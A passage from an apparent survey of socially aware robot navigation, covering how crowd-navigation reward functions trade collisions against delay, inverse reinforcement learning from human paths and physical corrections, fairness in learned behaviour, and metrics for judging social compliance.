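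Camera problems cause more consistent losses. Covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2% in *MolmoSpaces*, and strong blur cut the success rate of the policy in *RoboCasa-Shift* from 74% to zero. *OA-WAM* (2026) reports that, in tests on a real arm, moving the external camera lowered three policies' success rates by 20 to 50 percentage points, with 20 trials per condition. A bumped camera mount could therefore disable a policy that copes well with changes in lighting.

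A lower success rate doesn't show whether the robot stopped harmlessly or knocked something over. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measured both, in 80 simulated tasks. They counted a collision as unsafe if it moved another object by more than a centimetre, tilted it by more than about 6 degrees, or pressed on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. Their policies learned from demonstrations and not by RL. The best one, a version of π0.5, gave these results:

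| | Clean scene | Cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 61% |
| Success without unsafe contact | 66% | 48% |
| Attempts with unsafe contact | 12% | 32% |

Clutter reduced success by only 9 points but nearly tripled the share of attempts with unsafe contact. About one in five successes in clutter involved such contact. On a subset of 12 tasks, a policy trained only in clean scenes fell from 71% success to 24% when the researchers added clutter. A policy trained only in clutter reached 55% in clutter and 67% in clean scenes, so training in clutter seems worth the 4-point drop in clean scenes.

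Unsafe contact was also more common in tasks with several steps, occurring in 32% of attempts compared with 19% for single-step tasks. Nearly all of the increase came from failed attempts. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate until the robot is in a situation unlike its training, where it fails both to complete the task and to avoid obstacles.

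## Writing social compliance into a reward

A designer who wants a robot arm to be gentle can start from force limits in newtons, but consideration for pedestrians has no such unit. Even so, the designer can often use simple arithmetic to work out what a reward will favour before training begins.

### What SARL's reward favours

Chen and colleagues trained SARL, their attention-based policy for crowds, with a reward that later work has often reused. It depends on d, the smallest gap between the robot and any person during a step:

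| What happens in the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot hits someone | −0.25 |
| d is less than 0.2 metres | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Passing someone at 0.1 metres reduces the reward by 0.05 per step. Delay lowers the return only through the discount factor, which is 0.9. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, arriving after 10 seconds gives a return of 0.349 and arriving after 12 seconds gives 0.282, a difference of about 0.066.

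Suppose the quicker route passes someone at 0.1 metres, five seconds into the trip. Each step at that distance adds a penalty of about 0.03 after discounting, so the quicker route scores higher if the robot spends two steps there and lower if it spends three. With steps of a quarter of a second, the reward favours the quicker route if the robot brushes past someone, but not if it walks beside them. If robot and person are each 0.6 metres across and approach at a combined 2 metres per second, they are within 0.2 metres of each other for about 0.4 seconds. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore usually brush past to save two seconds.

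The reward also makes large risks worth taking. Suppose the robot can wait two seconds for a gap to clear, or go now and risk a collision halfway. Going now has the higher expected return if the chance of a collision is below about 13%. Never setting out earns zero, and the trip has a higher expected return than that unless the robot collides more than 70% of the time.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made similar comparisons for self-driving cars. Of nine published rewards, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Under all nine, a car no safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver could score higher by driving than by staying parked. SARL's reward ranks a crash below staying put, but it also tolerates frequent collisions.

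Later designers chose very different values. *HEIGHT* (2024) and *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* both penalise gaps below 0.25 metres. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) keeps SARL's 0.2 metres but multiplies the penalty by the length of a step. The table rescales each reward so that reaching the goal is worth 1:

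| Reward | Cost of hitting a person | Cost of one step at 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| SARL | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| *HEIGHT* | 1 | 0.0075 |
| H2INT | 2 | 0.15 |
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

The penalty for closeness varies twentyfold. The comparison is rough, because the three later reward functions also include a bonus for progress toward the goal, which HEIGHT and H2INT omit while the robot is too close to someone. Even so, multiplying by the step length has a large effect. With SARL's discount and no other changes, the robot could stay 0.1 metres from someone for about two and a half seconds before the quicker route stopped being worthwhile.

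### Teaching a robot to keep to one side

Distance alone doesn't tell a robot which side to pass on. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but easy to specify what they should not do. They added a fixed penalty to CADRL's reward whenever the robot's nearest neighbour is in one of three zones. For a right-hand rule, the zones cover:

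- an oncoming person 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the robot's right, because the robot should have kept right;
- a slower person up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the robot's left, because the robot should overtake on the left;
- someone within 2 metres who is crossing the robot's path in a particular direction.

The zones don't have to be precise. When the researchers made them 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes instead of 700 but led to much the same behaviour. Larger zones could make training unstable.

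Some conventions emerged without this penalty. Two identical CADRL agents meeting head-on each moved to the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. A newer network, also trained without the penalty, kept right in 90% of passing encounters but overtook on the right in 63% of cases, which mixes the right-hand and left-hand rules. When trained with the penalty, the network followed the right-hand rule in 98% of passing, 85% of crossing and 83% of overtaking encounters between two agents. The average delay rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds. With four agents, compliance fell to between 70% and 88%.

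These tests counted violations using the same zones as the reward, and every agent used the same policy. They show that the network learned the rule, but not that people would find its behavior polite.

The researchers also ran the right-hand policy on a vehicle in a busy university building, among students and tourists who had no part in the study. It drove to ten goals, on average more than 50 metres apart, at about walking speed. Around ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. This is better real-world evidence than there is for SARL, but there was no comparison run, so the side rule's contribution is unknown.

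A left-hand version worked about as well in simulation, because either rule prevents collisions if everyone follows it. But Chen and colleagues note that the side people pass on varies between countries. A right-hand robot in a left-hand country would move toward the same side as the person it was trying to avoid. Developers would have to train a separate policy, because the convention is built into the network. Even where the robot's rule matches the local convention, someone may be walking on the other side to reach a door, and the penalty still discourages the robot from passing on the free side.

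### Why one radius does not fit every place

Many closeness penalties draw on the four zones of interpersonal distance that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). Intimate distance extends to about 0.45 metres, personal distance to 1.2 metres and social distance to about 3.6 metres, with public distance beyond that. Hall based these figures mainly on middle-class adults from the northeastern United States and warned against applying them to everyone.

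*Socially-Aware Navigation* (Banisetty, Forer and colleagues, 2019) used a threshold of 1.5 metres in a planner to keep the robot in the social zone. At distances below the threshold, the penalty is e^(1/distance), which is 2.7 at 1 metre and 7.4 at half a metre. SARL's reward, by contrast, does not penalise a gap of 0.25 metres, which is within Hall's intimate distance.

Neither number works everywhere. In a lift 1.5 metres square, a person standing in the middle is only 1.06 metres from each corner, so a robot that must stay 1.2 metres away cannot get in. In a queue, a robot that stops 1.5 metres behind the last person may not seem to be queueing, and someone may step in front of it.

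In a hospital corridor, a large radius can leave the robot stuck in the way of a trolley, while a small one can let the robot pass too close to busy staff. Banisetty and colleagues quote a participant in a study of nurses and a hospital robot. The participant had "already been clipped by it" and was angry, not scared.

A radius around each person also leaves room for a robot to drive between two people who are talking. If they stand 2 metres apart, a half-metre radius around each leaves a one-metre gap, wide enough for a small robot. Banisetty and colleagues therefore add a penalty for approaching a group and a separate goal at the end of a queue. For an art gallery, they chose the robot's stopping place by hand, because finding it automatically would require recognising the artwork. Each new setting may need another term like these.

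The radius can also vary from person to person. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) sets it to 0.2 metres plus a score for how unpredictably the person moves. This gives erratic walkers more room, but it still doesn't account for whether the robot is in a lift.

### Courtesy as leaving people undisturbed

Another approach measures how much the robot changes what people do. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) defines a car's discourtesy as the extra cost it causes another driver. Cars that accounted for this left more space when merging in front of someone.

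DR-MPC, the policy that Han and colleagues trained among real people, has a similar term. At each step, it adds up a penalty over everyone in view:

disturbance = 5.6 × change in speed + 3.5 × change in direction

The robot receives a penalty of about 2.4 when a person slows by 0.3 metres per second and turns by 0.2 radians, compared with 15 for a collision. The term compares each person's movement with their movement at the previous step, so it also penalises the robot when someone turns into a shop for their own reasons. If the robot blocks a person walking at 1.3 metres per second, the penalty is 7.3 when they stop and zero while they stand waiting.

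In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) avoid both problems in simulation. They compute each person's next position with and without the robot's influence, and penalise the distance between the two. A person waiting for the robot to move would have walked on without it, so the penalty continues.

They tested this in 100 simulated runs on a pavement where people walked in both directions. Their policy disturbed people's paths least, shifting them by 0.69 metres on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for three other methods. But it also came closest to people, with an average minimum distance of 1.42 metres, compared with 1.49 to 1.63 for the others. Its ranking therefore depends on whether the methods are compared by disturbance or by distance.

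The result depends on how well the simulation predicts people's reactions. When Agrawal and colleagues checked their model against recordings of people near a robot, its predicted positions were off by 0.59 metres on average. An advantage of 7 to 9 centimetres might therefore disappear among real people. The model also assumes that people only move away from robots, although some approach out of curiosity. A robot that passes silently just behind someone may also startle them without changing their path.

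### When the terms conflict

SARL's reward allows frequent collisions, but raising the collision penalty enough to make them rare could keep the robot from learning. If a trip takes ten seconds and any collision happens halfway, the penalty would have to be about 590 before standing still scored better than a policy that collides once in a thousand trips. Early in training, a policy may collide on half its trips, and standing still then scores better once the penalty exceeds about 0.6. With a penalty of 590, such a policy may never move enough to learn how to avoid people.

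Han and colleagues found that penalising collisions too heavily kept their robot from making progress. They also penalise the robot 20 for barely moving, compared with 15 for hitting a person. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

Comfort can also compete with safety. In Han and colleagues' simulations, removing the disturbance penalty cut the share of runs that ended in a near-collision from 31% to 21%. *L2B* (2020) deals with a related conflict. A robot travels inefficiently if it always lets people move freely, but it disrupts the crowd if it clears its own path too actively.

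Designers must also choose whether to penalise closeness to only the nearest person or to everyone. SARL counts only the nearest, so the robot loses no more reward for squeezing past five people than for squeezing past one. Many other rewards, including the one in *SINRL* (2025), add up the penalties. If SARL did this, a robot 0.1 metres from six people would lose 0.30 per step, more than the 0.25 it loses for hitting one of them. In a full lift, the robot would keep losing reward while standing still. If a collision ended the attempt, a robot stuck there could score higher by hitting someone. Reducing the penalty in denser crowds lessens this problem, but it also weakens the penalty where closeness is most common.

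Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, give their robot a reward of up to 0.1 per step for stopping when someone is within 1.5 metres in front of it. If the robot stops half a metre from a person who is standing still, it earns about 0.067 per step and loses 0.02 as a time penalty, so it gets a small net reward for staying there. A large enough reward for reaching the goal can outweigh this, and on a real robot the trained policy moved smoothly among people. But the net reward for standing still is the kind of loophole that Knox and colleagues advise designers to look for.

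The same reward deducts 50 when the robot drives into someone it should have yielded to, but only 3.5 for other contact with people. The lower penalty is fair when someone walks into a stopped robot, but it also applies when the robot is moving and the person is outside its 90-degree forward zone. The reward deducts 9 for running out of time, so the robot is penalized less for hitting someone beside it than for arriving too late.

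### How much it helps to see the numbers

Supporters of hand-written rewards can reply that all these faults are visible. Anyone with the published values can find them with a calculator, and a designer who dislikes the penalty for closeness can change it. This is an advantage because a designer can rule out some dangerous rewards before a robot meets anyone.

It is harder to predict how a policy will behave under a reward that looks acceptable, so designers usually train a policy, watch it and adjust the reward's weights. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Vaglio and colleagues also chose their weights through preliminary training runs, and Han and colleagues list manual tuning as a limitation. Weights chosen this way may suit only one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Changing them later usually requires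 retraining the policy.

*EvoNav* (2026) automates some of this work by having language models write and improve reward functions for robots in crowds. The models' instructions list measures such as collision rate, travel time and average distance from people, but someone still has to decide whether those measures capture good behaviour.

Being able to read a reward also doesn't reveal terms that nobody thought to include. SARL's reward doesn't penalise blocking a doorway, startling someone from behind or driving between two friends, as long as the robot stays 0.2 metres away. Han and colleagues therefore propose that future work learn rewards from people.

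## Inferring social compliance from human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate trade-offs that few people could state, such as how many extra metres they would walk to avoid brushing past a stranger. A designer chooses which properties of a path count, such as its length and how close it comes to other people, but IRL estimates their weights from recordings of people.

### From observed paths to weights

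Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It gives every possible path a cost:

cost = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, meaning a measured property of the path, and each w is that feature's weight. The probability that a person takes a given path is then

P(path) = exp(−cost) / (sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths)

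Paths with higher reward are more likely, but every path has some probability, which allows for people who wander or misjudge a gap. "Maximum entropy" means that the model spreads probability as evenly as possible across paths while still matching the average features in the recordings.

To find the weights, a program starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

w ← w + η × (average the model expects − average observed)

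Here η is a small step size. If the model predicts that people will pass close to someone in 50% of encounters, but they do so in only 20%, the weight on closeness rises. The program stops when the predicted and observed averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on taxi routes around Pittsburgh, using GPS records from 25 drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles. The features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 53% of the 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route. The figure was 43% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route, and 51% for the best of the other IRL methods. Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a closely related method, which handles uncertain outcomes better, had become the most popular form of IRL.

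### Why the same behaviour fits different rewards

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour.

Suppose people in a corridor can either pass close to someone or take a detour of 1 metre, and 80% take the detour. Passing close costs w_c, and each extra metre costs w_l. The model predicts that

share who accept a detour of L metres = 1 / (1 + exp(w_l × L − w_c))

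For this to equal 80% when L is 1, w_c − w_l must be 1.386. Any pair of weights with that difference fits the recordings perfectly, but different pairs disagree about longer detours:

| Closeness weight | Length weight | Accept a 1 m detour | Accept a 2 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.886 | 0.5 | 80% | 71% |
| 3.386 | 2 | 80% | 35% |
| 0.693 | −0.693 | 80% | 89% |

The fitting program finds the weights in the last row if both start at zero, because each step lowers one weight by as much as it raises the other. These weights imply that people enjoy walking further. Maximum entropy doesn't prevent this, because it determines how likely each path is, and the probabilities of the two paths that people could take don't change from row to row.

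A thousand more hours of recordings from the same corridor would not help determine the weights either, but recordings with a different detour would. If half of the people accepted a 2-metre detour, only one pair of weights would fit both sets of recordings, 2.773 for closeness and 1.386 for length. Those weights would still be right only if the features captured why people took the detour. If people were avoiding a wet floor, the robot would wrongly learn that they were keeping their distance from others.

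### Learning how pedestrians share space

A pedestrian's path depends on what everyone nearby does. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) therefore applies the method to the paths of a whole group at once. Its features include travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to other people and to walls. A second set of weights covers choices such as passing on the left or right and walking through a group. A robot can therefore learn from recordings which side people pass on locally, whereas the hand-written rewards needed a separate rule for each convention.

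The researchers used two datasets. One contains 81 encounters from an hour in which four people walked around a test area of about 11 by 8 metres, memorising newspaper articles so that they would not think about how they walked. The other contains 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance, each involving three to five pedestrians. On encounters held back from training, the model predicted people's positions more accurately than three other methods: an earlier version of the same method, a relative of ORCA, and the social force model.

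Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether the paths came from humans. They accepted as human 79% of the real human paths, 68% of those from the new model, 40% of those from the earlier version and 35% of those from the social force model. That is a good result for realism, but none of the judges had to share a corridor with the walkers.

A robot can use the model to compute the most likely joint motion for itself and the people nearby, and then follow its own part. Always choosing the most likely path avoids some human faults. For example, if people pass close to others 20% of the time, the robot would avoid doing so, whereas choosing paths at random in the same proportions as people would reproduce the fault.

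Kretzschmar and colleagues compared this with a conventional path search that assumes people keep a constant velocity. They had recorded pairs of pedestrians avoiding a third person in a hallway, and in simulation they replaced the third person with the robot. The averages cover ten scenarios:

| Method | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
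| Path search, 0.2 m margin | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Path search, 0.8 m margin | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The learned model didn't freeze, and it kept almost as much distance from pedestrians as the cautious search did. But the test replayed recordings of pedestrians making room for a human, and their paths stayed the same whatever the robot did. This favours a method that assumes people cooperate.

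The researchers also ran the model on a robotic wheelchair among real people. In one encounter, a pedestrian insisted on the side the robot had chosen, and the robot, which replanned five times a second, gave way. These runs are demonstrations, without counts of successes and failures.

### Letting people push the robot

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues (2020) studied how people want a robot to pass them, rather than using recordings of how pedestrians treat each other. Thirteen participants stood in an office hallway while a robot with a force-sensitive shell drove past at 0.4 metres per second, and they pushed it onto the path they preferred.

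IRL then fitted a cost with three adjustable parts:

cost = c × path length + a × (distance from the direct route)² + b × exp(−σd²)

The last part penalises closeness to the person, where d is the distance between the robot and the person, b sets the size of the penalty and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Each participant corrected two runs, the robot updated its weights in under two minutes, and the participant then corrected two more runs.

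Kollmitz (2021), in *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments*, reports that participants easily learned to steer a robot by pushing it. Nobody took longer than 25 seconds to steer it around two traffic cones this way, while half of those with little joystick experience needed more than 30 seconds with a joystick. However, three of the 13 participants disliked the physical contact, and two felt uncomfortable.

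Participants then watched the robot drive past in three ways, without knowing how each path had been chosen. One path came from the learned weights, one repeated a path they had steered by joystick, and one only avoided obstacles. Most found the first two comfortable, and everyone said the third came too close. But many rated the learned path as rather too close, and some said the same of the path they had steered themselves.

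The learned paths closely matched the pushed ones in length and distance, so the fitting was not at fault. Kollmitz suggests that people put up with slightly unpleasant behaviour before they intervene, and that they tolerate a closer robot when they know they can influence it. Suppose someone would like a metre of space but pushes only when the robot comes within 0.7 metres. If the robot passes at 0.75 metres, they leave it alone, and IRL treats this path as what they wanted, so the robot gets no signal to move further away next time. Some participants left the robot alone in the second round and later complained about its distance.

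The study also covered only people who stood still. When Kollmitz applied the learned weights to a narrow passage with a person in it, the robot planned to squeeze past. She notes that waiting might have been better, but a cost function that doesn't include time can't represent waiting.

Virtual reality lets people demonstrate paths that they couldn't show by pushing the robot. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* uses RL to train a personalized navigation policy from a few such demonstrations. In its user study, people found the learned navigation more comfortable than classical navigation.

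The idea of learning from pushes came from manipulation. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that robots wrongly treat a push as a disturbance and resume their old motion afterwards. Their method treats the push as evidence about hidden weights in the robot's objective. If someone presses down on an arm that is carrying a cup across a table, the arm can raise its weight on staying low and keep the cup low for the rest of the task. This example has the same ambiguity as the corridor one, because the push could mean "stay low" or "stay away from my face".

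### Replacing features with a network

Hand-picked features limit what IRL can learn, so some researchers have a neural network calculate the reward directly from an image. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a narrow doorway. The network takes an overhead picture, the robot's goal and the recent movements of the robot and the person, and scores each cell of a 6-metre square. The robot plans a path through the high-scoring cells and uses ORCA to follow it.

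The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, so they added copies with slightly different starting points. They also marked where the demonstrator had paused, because otherwise the robot would not have learned to wait. Another training term gave neighbouring cells similar scores, so that the robot would not get stuck on isolated high-scoring spots.

In simulation, the robot had to get through a door while a person who never backed off approached from the other side. In five runs from each of 13 new starting arrangements, it succeeded about 92% of the time, compared with about 82% without the smoothing term. ORCA alone got through only in the three arrangements where the robot and person did not block each other. A version of ORCA with a rule for backing off also succeeded about 82% of the time, but took about 30 seconds longer.

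The robot learned to stand aside without a rule that told it to, as supporters of IRL hope robots can. But the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the rule it was tested against had two faults that a designer could fix quickly. That rule took ten seconds to detect a deadlock, then sent the robot back to its starting point, which was sometimes in the person's way. The tests also used only one simulated person and the same doorway as the demonstrations, and the experiment relied on an overhead camera, which a delivery robot does not have.

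The same mathematics works outside social settings. *TravSUITE* (2026) learns the cost of different kinds of terrain by comparing expert drivers' routes with those its own planner would have produced. Terrain is an easier subject in one respect because, unlike people, it doesn't react differently to a robot.

Another line of work imitates demonstrated paths without inferring a reward. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) attributes the accumulating errors of earlier methods to training one step at a time, and trains on whole trajectories instead. Imitation avoids having to choose between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but it gives engineers no explicit term to inspect, such as a weight on closeness to people.

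### Where human behaviour is a poor guide

All of these methods assume that the demonstrated behaviour is roughly what the robot should do. When the demonstrations are recordings of pedestrians, the methods also assume that people want a robot to behave like a person. Kollmitz cites research in which people didn't necessarily expect this. She also lists factors that affect the distance people prefer to keep from a robot, including its task, appearance and speed, and their familiarity with robots. A knee-high robot that copies human passing distances could still startle someone who doesn't see it coming.

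People also behave differently toward robots than toward each other. A model fitted to people walking among people would not predict the pedestrians who constantly make way for delivery robots, or those who block them for fun. Recordings in which people steer a robot by remote control, such as SCAND, avoid part of this problem because the pedestrians are reacting to a robot, but the operator has to guess how those pedestrians would like it to move.

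Small datasets of human behaviour are also likely to lack near-accidents. Kretzschmar and colleagues' two datasets contain 152 encounters. If one encounter in a thousand is a near-accident, a collection of that size has an 86% chance of containing none.

The absence of collisions from the recordings does carry some information. If a model has a separate feature for collisions, fitting raises the weight on that feature. But no finite weight makes the expected number of collisions exactly zero, so the weight keeps rising until the program stops. Its final value then depends on the training settings and is a poor measure of how bad people think a collision is. Kollmitz avoided this problem for walls and furniture by setting their cost to infinity by hand.

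When the demonstrations contain no near misses, the cost assigned to one depends on the formula the designer chose. Kretzschmar and colleagues' closeness feature grows as 1/d², while Kollmitz's levels off near the person. Suppose the demonstrations cover distances from half a metre to a metre. The curves 1/d² and 6.35 × exp(−1.85d²) both give a cost of about 4 at half a metre and 1 at a metre. At 0.2 metres, outside that range, the first gives 25 and the second 5.9. A robot forced to choose between a near miss and a long delay could choose differently under the two curves, although the data support both about equally.

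Demonstrations of what not to do can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* extends the maximum causal entropy method to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. In simulation and on data from a real robot, it learned faster and generalised better, especially with few successful examples. At low speed, people can safely act out failures such as blocking someone's way or cutting between friends. As in manipulation, though, these demonstrations cover only the failures that somebody thought to stage.

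Another precaution is to stop relying on learned behaviour in unfamiliar situations. *Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes* describes a system that detects situations unlike its training data and hands control to a hand-written reactive controller. This may prevent a collision, but the controller doesn't account for local social norms either.

### Whose habits the robot learns

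A robot that matches the average behaviour in its recordings favours the people who appear in them most often. Suppose 95% of pedestrians are content with half a metre of space, while 5%, among them some wheelchair users and people with white canes, need a full metre. The average is 0.525 metres, so a robot that matches it gives the second group 0.475 metres less than they need.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between people. In the corridor example, each person might take the detour four times out of five, or four people might always take it and a fifth never take it. The model fits both cases with the same weights, although in the second case the robot should treat the fifth person differently.

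Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that imitating people does not guarantee fair behaviour, because people discriminate and a robot can learn to do the same. If pedestrians in the recordings make room for adults in suits but not for teenagers, inverse reinforcement learning will find reward weights that reproduce this bias whenever its features can represent the difference. Leaving age and appearance out of the features reduces that risk, but then the robot can't give a wheelchair user more room.

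To treat different people differently, a robot also has to recognise them, and it can't apply learned courtesy to anyone its detector misses. Kollmitz built a detector that distinguishes pedestrians from people with crutches, walking frames or wheelchairs. Most of its training images show her colleagues using props in a robotics hall, and she writes that the detector probably needs more varied data to work equally well for everyone. Hurtado and colleagues cite a study in which detectors for self-driving cars made more errors with darker-skinned pedestrians.

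Studies with volunteers have a similar gap. Kollmitz's participants were 21 to 63 years old, so the robot could not learn from children how to pass them. Pushing the robot is also harder for people who can't easily reach it or see it approach.

Cultural differences are easier to handle in principle, because a developer can record people in a new city and refit the weights. It is harder to notice that the old weights are wrong. Hurtado and colleagues propose that robots keep checking their own decisions for systematic bias and update their navigation when they find it. Someone still has to decide what the robots should check for, since, by their account, navigation has no standard measure of fairness and a single one would be impractical across so many settings.

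### Asking which path is better

Preference learning asks people to compare two paths instead of demonstrating one. It usually assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost of A − cost of B))

The corridor formula also applies here, but the designer now chooses the comparison. A thousand hours of recordings could not distinguish the first two rows of the corridor table, but a researcher could do so by asking 20 people whether they would prefer the robot to pass close or take a 2-metre detour. Under the first row, about 14 would choose the detour, and under the second, about 7 would.

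Kollmitz's study shows why it might be useful to combine different kinds of human feedback. People who had pushed the robot onto a path often rated the result as too close, so their ratings contained information that their pushes did not. A robot that used both could have moved further away. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines these kinds of evidence, and in manipulation, OHP-RL already treats each human takeover as a preference.

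People's answers about robot behaviour also have weaknesses. If people tolerate a closer robot when they can push it away, they may also judge a robot in a video differently from one coming toward them. The people who answer may not be the people the robot meets. And researchers who ask for comparisons of only polite paths will not learn how people judge near-accidents.

Automatic scoring would take less human effort. Kathuria's group had earlier ranked demonstrations by how smoothly the people in them moved, so that the robot learned more from the smooth ones. Smoothness is a reasonable measure of how much a robot disturbs a crowd of adults, but toddlers move erratically, so a demonstration near one would rank low however well the robot behaved.

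Kathuria and colleagues propose, as future work, using a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to rate the quality of each demonstration. They report no results for this. Such a model could recognise what a smoothness score misses, such as a queue or a couple posing for a photograph. But its standards would come from its training data, which may favour the same majority.

A model that filters out rude demonstrations could also discard many polite ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 demonstrations are rude, and the model flags 90% of the rude ones and 5% of the polite ones. It would discard 9 rude demonstrations and about 50 polite ones. Losing 50 ordinary encounters would hardly matter, but a model is more likely to misjudge unusual ones, such as a wide detour around someone with a guide dog. The filter could then remove the few examples that might have taught the robot to give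 that person more room.

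## Testing whether a robot is socially compliant

A robot trained to stay half a metre away from people will usually pass a test that measures that distance. To find out whether people are content to share a corridor with it, testers need a measure that wasn't used in its training, and researchers have not agreed on one.

The broadest attempt at agreement came out of a 2022 symposium. Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while adapting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse. They divide this into eight principles, which the table applies to a corridor:

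| Principle | What the robot should do | What a record of positions can show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid running over feet or making anyone stumble | Collisions and near misses |
| Comfort | Avoid following close behind someone | Distance and speed, but not annoyance or stress |
| Legibility | Move to one side early, so that an oncoming person can tell where it will pass | When it moved, but not whether the person understood |
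| Politeness | Avoid cutting in, and say "excuse me" if it has to squeeze past | Cutting in, but not how considerate it seemed |
| Social competency | Keep to the side that local people keep to | Which side it took, if the tester knows the local rule |
| Understanding others | Go around two people who are talking | Its route, but not whether they were talking |
| Proactivity | Signal to a person to go first when both keep dodging the same way | How long the two blocked each other |
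| Contextual appropriateness | Pass closer with emergency medicine than with the post | Very little, unless the tester knows the errand |

From position data alone, researchers can judge little beyond whether the robot was physically safe. Francis and colleagues therefore regard ratings by people who were in the encounter as the gold standard. But ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, and the more often researchers ask for them, the more they disrupt the encounter.

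### What the common metrics count

Most papers rely on numbers that a computer can calculate. Success rate is the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal, and the other runs usually end in a collision or a timeout. Time to goal and path length measure efficiency. A standard combination, success weighted by path length, gives each run a score of

success × (shortest possible path / path driven)

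where success is 1 or 0. A robot that drives 25 metres to a goal 20 metres away scores 0.8, and one that never arrives scores 0.

The usual social metrics are also geometric. Minimum distance is the closest the robot comes to anyone. Intrusion time is the share of the trip the robot spends within a chosen radius of a person, often about half a metre. Time to collision is how long the robot and a person would take to collide if both kept their current velocities, so a 4-metre gap closing at 2 metres per second gives 2 seconds.

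Minimum distance doesn't measure how long a robot stays close to someone. A robot that briefly passes a person at 0.4 metres gets the same score as one that trails them at 0.4 metres for a minute. The percentage of a trip spent intruding on someone's space also depends on the trip's length, so a robot that intrudes for 3 seconds of a 20-second trip can halve its percentage by taking 40 seconds, with no reduction in the time it intrudes.

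Social metrics also depend on which runs are included. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates them only over successful runs, because other metrics already count collisions and timeouts. Suppose a robot spends 5% of its time too close to people in 80 successful runs and 40% in 20 runs that end in collisions. If all runs last equally long, the overall figure is 12%, but the paper would report 5%.

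### Two robots with the same scores

A delivery robot that meets a person head-on can drive straight ahead while the person steps aside, or move aside while the person walks straight ahead. If the passing distance is the same in both cases, every metric based on that distance is also the same.

Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated this with a robot and a person who start 20 metres apart:

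| | Only the person steps aside | Only the robot steps aside | Both step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Rate of entering personal space | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.63 s | 3.63 s | 4.79 s |
| Robot's average speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Robot's largest jerk | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes. The robot that never gives way is the fastest and smoothest of the three, so a tester using these metrics would slightly prefer it.

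Wenzel and Probst propose a metric that gives credit for resolving the conflict. It starts from how closely the two would pass if neither changed course:

conflict = 1 − (predicted passing distance / sum of their radii), or 0 if that is negative

The distance is between the centres of the robot and the person. If each has a radius of 0.3 metres, a head-on course has a conflict of 1. If the person turns enough to raise the predicted distance to 0.45 metres, the conflict falls to 0.25 and the person gets 0.75 of the credit. If the robot then raises the distance to 0.6 metres, it gets the remaining 0.25. In the simulations, the robot that drove straight ahead got no credit and the one that moved aside got all of it.

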